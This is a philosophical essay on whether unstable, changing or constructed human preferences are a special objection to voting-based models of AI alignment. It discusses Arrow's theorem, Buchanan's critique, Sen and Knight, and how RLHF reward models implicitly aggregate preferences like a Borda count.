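# Are unstable preferences a special objection to voting models of AI alignment?

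## What voting models of alignment take as given

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on human values and intentions. Because people's values conflict, part of the work is deciding whose values count and how to combine them. Some researchers have drawn on social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn many individual preferences into one collective decision. In a voting model of alignment, the standard an AI system should follow is the result of applying an agreed rule to people's preferences.

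Critics object that people have no fixed preferences to combine, since people change their minds, answer the same question differently on different days, and sometimes have no view until someone asks. Writers often trace this objection to James Buchanan's 1954 article on Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded modern social choice theory. Defenders of voting reply that unstable preferences are an equally serious problem for every method of learning human values, so they give no special reason to reject voting. The strength of the objection depends on whether the problem is in fact equally serious for every method, and on whether combining several people's preferences causes trouble that learning from one person does not.

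Supporters of voting models have known for some time that unstable preferences might be a problem. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, treated social choice as one of three possible routes to fair principles for AI, along with a global consensus on human rights and the principles people would choose without knowing their own place in society. He warned that individual preferences are often inconsistent and vary with how a choice is described. Baum (2020) divided the design of a social-choice AI into decisions about standing (whose views to include), measurement (how to identify them) and aggregation (how to combine them). Whether instability is only a measurement problem depends on what the voting model assumes about what it combines.

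### Profiles, rules and Arrow's theorem

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether she can safely take twice her prescribed dose of a painkiller. Its developers are considering three policies. Under "full", the assistant sets out what is known about the dose and its dangers. Under "caution", it gives general information with a warning and tells her to ring a pharmacist. Under "refer", it declines and sends her to a doctor. Three people rank the policies from best to worse:

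- Ana: full, caution, refer
- Ben: caution, refer, full
- Chloe: refer, full, caution

Chloe would rather leave the matter to a doctor, but she thinks a hedged half-answer is the worst outcome of all.

These three lines are a preference profile, the list of everyone's rankings of the same options at one time. An aggregation rule turns a profile into one collective ranking or choice. Arrow called a rule that returns a whole ranking a "social welfare function". The obvious rule, a majority vote between each pair of options, fails here. Ana and Chloe prefer full to caution, Ana and Ben prefer caution to refer, and Ben and Chloe prefer refer to full. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, and it leaves the developers with no best policy.

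In 1951 Arrow asked whether any rule could do better, and laid down conditions for an acceptable one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five in their now standard form. The rule must return a result for every possible combination of individual rankings (unrestricted domain). The result must be a ranking, which may include ties but not cycles (social ordering). If everybody strictly prefers full to refer, the collective ranking must put full above refer (weak Pareto). No one person's strict preferences may always prevail (nondictatorship). The collective order of two options must depend only on how people order those two, so Chloe's low opinion of caution must not affect whether full ranks above refer (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Arrow proved that with three or more options no rule satisfies all five.

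Unrestricted domain is the condition that bears most directly on unstable preferences. With ties allowed, a person can rank three options in 13 ways, so three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles, and the rule must give a result for each. Arrow required this because the group wants a rule before anybody knows what its members prefer. Ana doesn't have to keep her ranking. If she puts refer on top next month, the group has a different profile, which is already one of the 2,197, and the rule gives the result for that profile. The theorem is about the function from profiles to collective rankings, and a change of mind changes only the function's input.

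The independence condition does tie different profiles together. It requires the same collective order of full and refer at any two profiles in which each person orders that pair the same way. Ian Little objected in 1952 that when tastes change we get a new world and a new order, and have no reason to demand that the new order correspond to the old. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, following Amartya Sen and others, this is an objection to coordinating results across profiles, not to requiring that a rule handle many profiles. Independence also constrains the rule, and doesn't require people to keep the same preferences after stating them.

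Arrow's framework does require each person's preferences to be coherent at the moment of aggregation. Each person must be able to compare every pair of options, and the comparisons must be consistent, so someone who prefers full to caution and caution to refer must also prefer full to refer. If a person's preferences fail this test in a single sitting, the rule cannot take them as input. The theorem can therefore accommodate people who change their rankings, but not people who lack one, and the phrase "unstable preferences" tends to hide this difference.

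### Voting rules, chosen and unchosen

Most of the argument about voting and AI concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models on human judgements. Raters see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, usually a neural network, to score outputs in a way that predicts the raters' picks, and use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards outputs with high predicted reward. The usual method of fitting the reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater picks output *a* over output *b* is e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)), where *u* is the score to be learned. Raters are equally likely to pick either output when the scores are equal, and become nearly certain to pick the higher-scoring one as the gap grows.

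This process includes no vote and assumes that every rater's choices reflect one true reward function, apart from noise. The case for using social choice starts from the premise that this assumption is false. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that when raters disagree, fitting one reward model to their pooled labels already aggregates their preferences, and does so opaquely. They proposed making the aggregation explicit. In one version, a jury replaces the single rater, each juror ranks the candidate outputs, and a social welfare function deliberately chosen by the developers merges the rankings before they are used to train a reward model. In another, developers train a model of individual raters, use it to simulate the ratings of a representative population, and combine those ratings. Conitzer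 and colleagues expected the results to be fairer, more accurate on questions of fact, and easier for the public to accept.

Conitzer and colleagues did not claim that the theory supplies one correct rule. They gave an example with 23 voters and three options in which three respected methods each produce a different ranking and a different winner. They concluded from Arrow's theorem that an ordinal rule has to give up some of the independence condition, which leaves many rules to choose from. In a short section on human psychology, they also conceded that preference elicitation often idealises people as having well-defined and consistent preferences. They asked whether the "true" values that designers would try to recover by correcting for biases correspond to anything real. Their paper therefore contains a large part of the critics' objection, even though it recommends voting.

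Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, drew a gloomier conclusion from the same theorem. He modelled each rater as having a complete and transitive ranking of possible interactions with the system, applied Arrow's result to the group, and inferred that no unique voting rule could align a model through RLHF while treating raters equally. He added Sen's theorem on the conflict between individual rights and unanimous preference, and concluded that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible. He advised developers to disclose their voting rules and build systems for narrower groups of users. His inference is stronger than Arrow's theorem supports. A rule may be acceptable even if it fails one of Arrow's conditions, and rules that relax independence can still treat all raters alike. Mishra's list of conditions also omits unrestricted domain, which the impossibility result requires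 because majority rule can satisfy the other conditions over a suitably limited range of profiles. His premise about the raters is that their rankings are coherent, so his argument would be unaffected if every rater's ranking changed daily.

Both papers treat voting as something developers might choose to adopt, but Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that ordinary preference learning can already amount to a voting rule called the Borda count. With three options, the Borda count awards two points for each first place, one for each second and none for a last. Equivalently, it ranks options by their average rate of winning against the others. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks the options in exactly the Borda order. This is because, at the best fit, each option's predicted wins, summed over all its opponents,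 must match its observed wins, apart from a small correction for regularisation. Predicted wins rise with an option's score, so an option with more observed wins gets a higher score.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters share Ana's ranking and 40 share Ben's. Full wins 60 per cent of its contests with each rival, so it averages 60 per cent. Caution wins 40 per cent of its contests with full and all of its contests with refer, so it averages 70 per cent. The reward model therefore scores caution highest, although 60 raters think full is best. If the developers had never offered refer for comparison, full would have won. This violates independence, which is how the Borda count escapes Arrow's theorem, but nobody in the example chose independence as the condition to give up.

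Voting models also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagined a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which spares the majority a small annoyance but deprives poorer students of information they badly need.

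The equivalence between RLHF and the Borda count assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can take any shape. Real pipelines don't meet these conditions. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter that derives a similar link for a related training method, direct preference optimisation, warns that the implicit rule changes if some kinds of response are oversampled or if different pairs go to different pools of raters. Limits on the reward model can cause worse failures. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that when voters' preferences are linear in a fixed representation of the outputs, a reward model trained in the usual way can rank *b* above *a* even if every voter prefers *a*, which the Borda count would never do. A richer model doesn't necessarily fix this, since the failure persists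 for polynomials of any fixed degree and for some small neural networks. However, *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) cites work in which RLHF does respect majorities, given a practical assumption about how raters label. So "implicit Borda count" describes RLHF accurately under ideal conditions, but deployed systems may follow a more complicated rule that no one has written down.

Alignment methods that don't hold an explicit vote still combine preferences by some rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that when a reward model is trained on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors, the resulting system optimises an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences. A critic who rejects voting because preferences are unstable, and recommends ordinary RLHF with many raters instead, is therefore still relying on an aggregation rule, but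 one that hasn't been stated.

### Four kinds of instability

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the Borda theorem for "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or a momentary lapse of attention. The pooled win rates are the same if 40 per cent of raters always pick refer over full and the rest never do, or if every rater picks refer 40 per cent of the time. Pooled win rates therefore can't be used to distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person. Inconsistency within one person can have at least four sources, and each casts doubt on a different premise of the voting model.

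The mildest form of instability is response noise, where the same person answers the same question differently without any change of view. Ana favours full, but late in a long session she misreads the screen and picks refer, so the record no longer matches her ranking. Noise therefore threatens the premise that the recorded profile matches the real one, though within limits statistical methods can correct for it. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that if the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, the fitted scores still rank the options by their expected value to the raters. This guarantee does not cover errors that lean one way, as when tired raters drift towards the shortest answer.

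In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which came up twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled so that participants would not recognise them. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated case between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the case involved many trade-offs. Some of this must be noise. But when the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, agreement between a person's models fell as the time between sessions grew, which is hard to explain by lapses of attention alone. Some participants seemed to settle on a policy that considered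 fewer features, while others became erratic. The researchers concluded that records of choices are poorly suited to showing how or why someone's preferences changed.

Preference change is a real shift over time in how a person ranks the options, whether or not reasons prompted it. Ben learns that many people who ask about painkillers at night cannot reach a doctor or a pharmacist, and he moves "full" from last place to first. Both of his rankings were genuine when he gave them. Such changes threaten the premise that a profile collected during training still represents people when the assistant is in use. Arrow's theorem applies whichever ranking Ben gives, as the 2,197 profiles showed, and a developer could in principle poll him again and rerun the same rule. But a reward model trained once on fixed labels keeps applying his old ranking. In the kidney study, the error rates of trained models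 rose over time for the participants whose answers and decision models were both unstable.

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question, having had no settled ranking beforehand. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, base much of their case against fixed-preference approaches on decades of research into this effect. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate and turn against it when they hear the matching death rate. Expressed preferences also differ according to whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A rater, Dev, who has never thought about painkiller questions might rank a full answer first if told that 95 in 100 of its readers come to no harm, but last if told that 5 in 100 do come to harm.

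Ana's slips scatter around a view she holds, so repeated questions can recover it. Dev has no such view, so averaging his answers over many wordings yields a figure that depends on which wordings the survey designer included. His case threatens the premise that a preference profile exists before anyone asks for it. Rankings formed on the spot also aren't guaranteed to be complete and transitive, which is the one thing Arrow's framework requires of individuals. If Dev's rankings happen to meet that requirement, Arrow's theorem applies to them as it does to any others, but it doesn't address whether they were his in a sense that should give them authority over a machine.

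Endogenous preferences are rankings that change because of the decision procedure or AI system meant to respond to them. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people come to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak, so asking Dev to vote for caution may help to make him a supporter of caution. An AI system that millions of people use every day is a larger concern. If the developers adopted refer, users might come to feel after a year that medical questions do not belong in a chat window. If they adopted full, the same users might get used to frank answers and resent anything less. Either policy would then have majority support that the policy itself had produced. Kanwal and Tran conclude that alignment has to govern how AI systems influence preferences over time, as well as satisfy the preferences people have now. Their paper offers a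 framework and reviews other people's evidence, but it does not measure how strongly assistants of this kind shift opinion, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

Voting models assume that the result of a vote does not change people's preferences. This assumption may not hold if preferences are endogenous, meaning that they are shaped by the result itself. An aggregation rule turns people's rankings into a result. If that result then changes the rankings, the rule and the current rankings are not enough to predict which policy people will support once they live with it. Arrow avoided this problem by assuming that the decision process does not alter individual values.

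## Buchanan's objection to Arrow and the answers to it

Arrow stated that assumption openly. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), he wrote that individual values are "taken as data" and that the decision process cannot alter them. In the same passage, reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he called this the standard view in economics and named Thorstein Veblen, J. M. Clark and Frank Knight as writers who thought it unrealistic. He also saw that if the method of choosing can change people's values, it becomes much harder to say what makes one method better than another, because the standards people use to judge a method may depend on which method was used.

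Arrow's 1951 assumption excludes only endogenous preferences, meaning those changed by the collective decision itself. He expected preferences to change and wanted the collective ranking to change with them. A year earlier, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, he had written that society's ranking of two options will generally change when individuals' values change. He thought anyone who denied this must believe in a social good that exists independently of what individuals want. He also let people rank options by any standard they liked, including ideals of equality and "values about values". Ben's revised ranking of the painkiller policies therefore fits the framework, but the preferences of users who come to favour "refer" because a vote made it the policy do not.

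Knight, one of the doubters Arrow named, had taught James Buchanan, who later helped to found public choice theory, the economic study of political decisions. Buchanan criticised Arrow's book in 1954. Arrow had stated his assumption about values openly, so a critic could object to the simplification but could not claim that Arrow had made it by oversight.

### The argument of 1954

According to the Public Choice Society (2024), economists and political scientists took Arrow to have shown that democracy, in the sense of majority voting, could not work. Buchanan (1954) argued against that conclusion in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*. Denis (2017), in *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, quotes Buchanan's article section by section and rejects nearly all of it, but his commentary is a useful guide to the argument.

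Buchanan began with Arrow's term "social welfare function", which he thought conflated the procedures a group uses to reach decisions, such as voting, with a rule a theorist may look for that turns everyone's rankings into one. He claimed that the procedures can produce consistent choices even when no such rule exists.

He next denied that a group can be rational or irrational. If only individuals have ends and values, he argued, then society has no scale of values against which to judge its choices. If society is an organism with its own values, its choices can be judged, but only by those values. Arrow judged the group's rationality by its members' values, which Buchanan called a logical inconsistency. This part of the argument does not depend on whether people change their minds. Buchanan's individualism predated Arrow's book. Essential Scholars' *The “Organismic” versus the Individualistic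 Conception of Collective Choice* (2023) traces it to a 1949 article on government finance, in which he wrote that terms such as "social utility" and "social welfare" are of little use in discussing policy.

Buchanan allowed that one can test a procedure for consistency in the ordinary sense, by checking whether its results are complete and transitive. But he complained that Arrow had left out time. A group that votes today can vote again next year, and its members talk in between. Buchanan inferred from the description of democracy as government by discussion that people's values change while they are deciding, since discussion would otherwise have no point.

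Arrow treated the majority cycle as a defect, but Buchanan thought it kept decisions open to revision over time. Given the rankings of Ana, Ben and Chloe, two of the three will always prefer some other policy to the one the developers have adopted, so a majority always has a reason to reopen the question. The group can try a policy, argue about it, replace it and perhaps move towards consensus. Buchanan feared that if majority preferences formed a consistent ranking, the majority could impose its favourite permanently, which would amount to a dictatorship of the majority.

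Buchanan used both cycles and changes of mind in his argument, but they are separate phenomena. Ana, Ben and Chloe produce a cycle even though their rankings stay fixed. For Buchanan, the possibility of preference change is a reason to keep a question open, because further discussion might bring people closer together.

Buchanan held that a market never asks people to decide anything collectively, so its results are as consistent as the individual choices that make it up. Austrian-school economists, who are sceptical of central planning, later built on this. In *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making*, Boettke and Leeson argued that market socialism needs either a stable social welfare function or democratic control of resources, and that Arrow's theorem therefore counts against market socialism but not against markets. Denis objects that Arrow applied his theorem to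 both voting and markets, and that the proof mentions neither. By analogy with Buchanan's claim, if each AI user could choose full, caution or refer for her own conversations, the developers would need no collective ranking of the three, though this helps only where one user's setting has little effect on anybody else.

Judging by Denis's page references, the distinction between rule and procedure and the attack on collective rationality take up about half of Buchanan's article. The next two or three pages cover time, discussion and majority cycles, and the last page or so covers markets. Preference change is therefore a supporting premise in the middle of an article whose main target is the idea of a rational society. Denis answers Buchanan almost line by line but doesn't treat preference change as a separate argument.

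In "Individual Choice in Voting and the Market", a companion article published later in 1954, Buchanan defined a rational individual in the usual way, as someone who can rank the alternatives transitively. He did not claim that year that people have no rankings to combine. Critics of voting models who cite him for the view that preferences are too unstable to aggregate attribute to him a stronger view about individuals than he held at the time.

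### Arrow's reply and the rationality of groups

Arrow answered in 1963, in a commentary added to the second edition of his book. He wrote that his critics, including Buchanan, had misunderstood both his position and the implications of their own. He had used "collective rationality" to mean only that, for any given set of individual rankings, the social choices are consistent with an ordering. The phrase described a pattern in a rule's results and did not imply a group mind. He also pointed out that Buchanan, by then writing with Gordon Tullock, had himself made the selection of a constitution the central step in social choice.

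Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, thought Arrow had conceded too much. Arrow had written that a group may agree on a decision rule for reasons of convenience and necessity, without anyone in particular treating the results as evaluations. Levi objected that this leaves preferences that belong to no one, while Arrow still held social choices to the standards we use to criticise an agent. Levi argued that applying those standards to a group means treating it as an agent in the only sense that matters for the theory. He saw no harm in this, since economists already treat a family as a single consumer with preferences and a budget, and firms and governments also choose in pursuit of goals.

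Levi then turned to Buchanan's charge of inconsistency. Buchanan had argued that a society either has no values or has values independent of its members'. Levi observed that a person can aim to promote other people's welfare, and that her preferences will then depend on theirs. No rule of logic prevents an institution from doing the same. This seems to me a decisive answer to the charge as Buchanan stated it, because a society could also have values that depend on its members'.

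Levi added in a footnote that Arrow's formal framework also fits a single person who wants to promote the welfare of others. Developers choosing a painkiller policy are in much the same position. Whether or not the public has a mind, the assistant must do something when a user asks about a double dose, and a standard that ranks the possible responses in a cycle gives it no guidance. Training makes coherence matter more, because a reward model's scores always put outputs in a single order, even if the raters as a group have no such order. A voting model of alignment requires the system's standard to be coherent, so Buchanan's claim that only individuals can be rational does little to weaken the model.

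Giving up collective rationality (the requirement that society's choices form an ordering), as a follower of Buchanan might, would not remove the impossibility either. In his 1998 Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen cited his own proof that a result exactly like Arrow's holds without requiring social choices to be internally consistent.

One can still press a more modest form of Buchanan's complaint and ask why a group's decisions should have to form a complete ranking. Levi shared some of this doubt on different grounds. Arrow assumed that a rational chooser settles every conflict of values before acting. Levi questioned whether even an individual must do that, and if an individual may reasonably choose while her values still conflict, a group may too. Levi's argument is a better basis than Buchanan's for relaxing Arrow's ordering condition because it doesn't depend on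 whether groups exist as agents.

Arrow's reply adds nothing about changing values to what he had said in 1951. His definition of collective rationality starts from "any given set of individual orderings" and doesn't cover how the procedure itself affects those orderings. Buchanan's remark about discussion therefore still holds as a description of something Arrow had knowingly set aside.

### Today's choice from today's rankings

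Denis deals with time more directly, arguing that the theorem concerns a ranking of the states of the world that a group could bring about today. Tomorrow the group may know more, the options may have different costs, and its members may want different things. Arrow's conditions don't require the group to repeat today's choice. Buchanan therefore compared unlike things when he set the consistency of one decision against the benefits of being able to revise it.

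This is right as an account of the theorem, since a new profile is only a new input to the rule. For example, once Ben moves "full" from last place to first, he and Ana agree completely, the cycle disappears, and majority voting ranks "full" first, "caution" second and "refer" last.

Ben's change also weakens Buchanan's defence of cycles. If discussion can change people's values, a majority that agrees today may break up next year, so a consistent ranking need not entrench anyone. People can vote again, which keeps the decision provisional with or without a cycle. Cycles help losers most in a group whose members never change their minds, because only a different coalition can then change the result. Buchanan's emphasis on changing values therefore reduces his need for cycles as a safeguard.

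Cycles also have a drawback that he played down. Boettke and Leeson describe a city council with a vacant lot that could become a park, a parking garage or a school. The three members' rankings form a cycle, so any use can win, depending on which pair the council votes on first. Whoever sets the order of votes can decide the outcome. A minority gains little protection from the cycle unless it controls the agenda.

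The same example, however, shows that Buchanan was right on a different point, that a group can have a working decision procedure without having a social ordering. The council reaches a decision under any fixed order of votes, even though majority preference gives it no ranking of the three uses. Denis accuses Buchanan of manufacturing the distinction between a decision procedure and a social welfare function, arguing that all regular procedures follow some rule. They do, but Arrow's term "social welfare function" covers only rules that produce a whole ranking, and a vote with a fixed agenda produces only a winner.

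Denis's division between today and tomorrow is also less clean than he suggests, because one reason for a group to want a ranking is that it can use it again later. In his 1950 article, Arrow described a community that expects to choose repeatedly and sometimes finds that one of its options is unavailable. Like a consumer with "constant wants" who faces changing prices, the community ranks all the options "once for all" and takes the highest available one each time. If people's preferences change between occasions, the community has to compute a new ranking, and the old one loses much of its use.

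Arrow's reason still holds in part, because options can drop out before anyone changes her mind. The developers might adopt full on Monday, learn from their lawyers on Tuesday that they cannot offer it, and need to know which of the other two policies people prefer. The same ranking would be a weaker guide for an assistant that stays in use for a year. Denis's answer protects the theorem from Buchanan's complaint about time, but a developer still has to decide how long "today" lasts and whether an old vote keeps any authority afterwards.

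His answer also presupposes that people have rankings today. Buchanan came to doubt this, though mainly in later work. Coker and Emmett, in *Frank Knight and the Origins of Public Choice*, quote a lecture he published in 1964, "What Should Economists Do?", in which he described a paradox in the theory of choice. If an agent's utility function, a numerical summary of her preferences, is fully defined in advance, her choice is mechanical and involves no decision, but if it is not fully defined, her choice is real and nobody can predict it. On the second view, a person's ranking takes shape as she chooses, so it is a constructed preference.

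Dev, who had no view on painkiller policies until a survey asked him, is a case of this kind. The reply that the theorem concerns only today's rankings doesn't help here, because Dev has no ranking until someone words the question. Denis's argument doesn't address this part of Buchanan's thought. But Buchanan stated the paradox for a single choosing agent, with no group or vote. By itself, it is a problem for any method that treats Dev's answers as a record of what he already wanted, and is no reason to single out methods that then combine his answers with other people's.

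### Knight and Buchanan on discussion

Buchanan credited much of this to Knight. In a 1922 essay, Knight wrote that it is the nature of wants "to change and grow", and that a sensible person chiefly wants more and better wants. A year later he contradicted the proverb that there is no disputing about tastes, saying that people dispute about them more than about anything else. He concluded that satisfying wants cannot be the final test of value, since people do not regard their own wants as final.

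This objection goes further than one from instability. Even if Ana's ranking never changed and every survey recorded it without error, Knight would deny that satisfying it settles what is good for her, because she may wish she wanted something else. Arrow had a partial answer, since the rankings in his framework can express people's considered standards, including their views about which desires ought to count. Once Ana has thought about her wants and reached a conclusion, she can report a ranking that reflects it. But the framework leaves out the thinking itself and the conversations that prompt it.

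Buchanan held a similar view for decades. In 1959 he wrote that the purpose of political discussion is "precisely that of changing 'tastes' among social alternatives". In 1978 he objected to George Stigler and Gary Becker's proposal that economists should assume utility functions are stable over time and alike across people. On that assumption, he said, nobody could invest in learning to appreciate music. He also contrasted people with his dog, which, he suggested, had no desire to become different.

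Emmett (2020), in *James M. Buchanan and Frank H. Knight on democracy*, finds that both men understood democracy as government by discussion, but that Knight used the phrase more broadly. For Knight, discussion helps people coordinate their decisions and actions so that they can make constitutional decisions, which set the rules under which they will act together. He also saw discussion as the way a society coordinates its norms and values. For Buchanan, on Emmett's reading, democracy as discussion occurs only at the constitutional level.

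That difference affects what a critic of voting models can take from Buchanan or Knight. If discussion belongs only to the choice of rules, the public should discuss which aggregation rule the developers will use and who will have a vote. An ordinary vote on painkiller policies could then use people's rankings as they are. A follower of Knight could not stop there, because discussion would keep shaping the values behind every later vote, and a profile would record people's rankings at only one moment in that discussion. The complaint that voting treats people's values as finished is therefore closer to Knight than to Buchanan as Emmett describes him.

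Emmett's reading fits Buchanan's constitutional writings better than his early ones. The 1959 remark is about social alternatives in general, and in the 1954 article, debate continues after particular majority decisions. Buchanan may have narrowed the role of discussion as his interest moved from everyday votes to the rules that govern them. Either way, a critic who uses the 1954 argument about changing values to object to ordinary votes cannot assume that Buchanan's later theory supports the objection.

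### Sen on how values form

In *Rationality and Social Choice* (1995), Amartya Sen agreed that public discussion helps to form people's values, but he did not conclude that a theory of how to combine their views is misconceived. Discussion and aggregation can be successive steps in one process, in which people first examine their views together and then apply a rule to combine the views they then hold.

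Sen's theory of justice and his social choice theory both start from the views of individuals. In *Individual judgments and social choice in Sen's idea of justice and democracy*, Gilardone and Baujard (2013) argue that the main difference is that the theory of justice treats those views as evolving, while standard social choice theory takes them as given and so excludes, by definition, the question of how they form. To reconcile the two, they replace preferences with "positional judgements", a notion they draw from Sen's philosophical work.

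A positional judgement depends on the position of the person making it. The moon looks about as large as the sun to someone on Earth, but not to a traveller in space, and each would see what the other sees if they changed places. A person's position includes her knowledge, languages and concepts as well as her location. It also includes her involvement in what she is judging, so someone who commits a murder and someone who fails to prevent it have different relations to the death. Disagreements that look like differences of taste may therefore come from differences in position.

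On this reconstruction, such judgements change through sentiments and wider information. Ben changed his mind because of wider information. He had ranked the painkiller policies from the position of someone who can ring a pharmacist, and he revised his ranking when he learned about people who cannot. Calling his preferences unstable would be accurate but misleading, since his later ranking takes in more of the relevant facts. Keswani and colleagues' kidney study showed that records of choices alone aren't enough to establish that a change came from wider information.

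Sen accepts Buchanan's premise that discussion changes values, but not the inference that Arrow's approach must fail. However, Gilardone and Baujard call public reasoning a central but vague notion in Sen's thought, and say that he lacks an account of the kind of communication that improves judgements. In his Nobel lecture, Sen describes public communication as crucial to the use of social choice theory because formal results need informal explanation and open scrutiny. He doesn't say there how long people should talk, who should supply the information, or how to tell persuasion from manipulation.

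Developers using a voting model of alignment have to make those practical decisions before they count any votes. They could survey people about the painkiller policies in five minutes, or bring them together for a weekend with doctors, pharmacists and patients. The two procedures might produce different profiles, and an aggregation rule would return a result for each without settling which profile to use. Arrow's 1951 warning applies here, because participants in each procedure may end up endorsing the one that shaped them. The choice of procedure remains even when there is only one person to consult. A developer who learns only from Ana still has to decide whether to ask her before or after she has talked to a pharmacist.

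## Whether unstable preferences defeat every value-learning method equally

Unstable preferences cause some problems even without voting, since a developer who learns only from Ana still has to choose when to ask her. The researchers who now press the objection hardest direct it at the whole practice of aligning AI systems with preferences, of which voting is only one form.

### What the modern critics object to

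In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the practice "preferentist" and break it into four claims: people act, roughly, to satisfy their preferences; a rational agent maximises expected utility; a system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences; and a system serving many should satisfy their aggregate preferences. Voting models are based on a version of the last claim.

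Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use constructed preferences to attack the claim about how people act. Saying that Dev prefers refer to full means only that he ranks refer above full. They call this notion of preference thin because it leaves out his reasons. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other where possible, and then decides. Dev might judge refer safer and full more honest, and find no way to weigh safety against honesty. He then has a "preferential gap", which means he neither ranks one option above the other nor regards them as equally good. If a survey makes him pick one, it will record his choice as a preference.

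A developer can also infer less from Dev's pick without knowing his reasons. Dev may have chosen "refer" because he fears an overdose, or because he dislikes taking advice from a machine. Either reason would lead him to choose it for a question about painkillers, but only the second would for a question about a recipe. This problem would be just as serious if Dev were the assistant's only user.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss changing preferences even for a system that serves one person. Some people change their preferences because they learn something, as Ben did with the painkiller policies, and a developer can then aim at what the person would want if she were better informed. But people also drift, adapt to whatever is available, or set out to acquire new values, as when someone practises an art in order to appreciate it. Their later preferences may be no better informed than their earlier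 ones, so there is no single correct set for a developer to recover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider aggregating the preferences of a person's selves at different times. They object that someone would have to decide how much weight each self gets, and that a person is more than a collection of moments. Part of the social choice problem can therefore arise even when a system serves only one person.

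Kanwal and Tran criticise just as wide a range of methods. They argue that inverse reinforcement learning, cooperative methods and RLHF all represent a person's preferences as a single objective whose authority never changes. Methods that combine several people's values, including voting, negotiated agreements and written constitutions, take in a wider range of values, they argue, but still don't model how values change. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, also criticises preference-based methods in general. She also cites evidence about individuals, from two decision-making experiments in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference don't allow.

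Neither of the longer papers establishes that unstable preferences are a worse problem for voting than for learning from one person, though both comment on groups. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that incomparability becomes more severe when one has to compare how good a choice is for different people. This is a difficulty for adding up utilities, which requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Majority voting uses only rankings and makes no such comparison, so the remark gives little reason to think it faces a special problem. Kanwal and Tran write that the challenges "intensify" when many users' preferences evolve together. Their remark does concern instability, but it is a short passage without a worked model or measurements.

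### The reply in six steps

A defender of voting can use this breadth in an argument. The steps below are a reconstruction and not any one author's words.

1. People's preferences are unstable. People answer inconsistently, change their views, form views when someone asks, or adapt to the system that serves them.
2. A voting model takes preferences as its input, so their instability damages it.
3. Every other value-learning method also relies on people's choices, ratings or statements, so instability damages it too.
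4. The damage to each of those methods is as great as the damage to voting.
5. A difficulty is a special reason to reject an approach only if it counts more heavily against that approach than against the alternatives.
6. Unstable preferences are therefore no special reason to reject voting.

Applying the test for a distinctive objection in step 5 requires a named alternative, a particular kind of instability, and a measure of success that suits both methods. The damage to a method is how much worse it does with unstable preferences than it would have done with stable ones. Step 3 is the claim that this damage is above zero for every method, and step 4 is the claim that it is the same size for every method. The conclusion depends on step 4, which doesn't follow from step 3.

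A developer choosing between methods also needs to know how well each one performs when preferences are unstable. Suppose instability raises one method's error rate from 10 to 20 per cent and another's from 30 to 35 per cent. Instability harms the first method more, but that method is still the better choice because its error rate remains lower.

Baum (2020) made a related argument in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that approaches to AI ethics that don't use social choice "face similar issues", such as whether to count future generations and whether to count the AI itself. These are questions about standing, because designers of a utilitarian system must decide whose welfare matters, much as designers of a voting system must decide who votes. Baum didn't claim that unstable preferences are equally damaging to both kinds of approach.

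Baum's discussion of measurement supports the opposite conclusion. He argued that people have no single, consistent set of ethical views, so the answer a designer gets depends on how she asks. He cited a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses compared with present ones. The discount rates in those studies ran from minus 6 per cent, which values the future above the present, to infinity, which gives the future no value. Much of the spread appeared to come from differences in how researchers measured the rates. Baum also imagined an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that copied her driving would speed, while one that asked her how cars ought to drive would save energy.

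Baum's alternative to social choice is a "predetermined" ethical view, which designers fix in advance and apply regardless of what society thinks. Such a system doesn't have to measure anyone's ethical views, so inconsistent answers can't affect it. Baum concluded that the decisions social choice requires, including how to measure views, weaken the case for it and strengthen the case for predetermined views. His paper therefore supports the claim that different approaches share problems about standing, but predetermined views are a counterexample to the claim that instability affects every approach equally.

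### What four methods hold fixed

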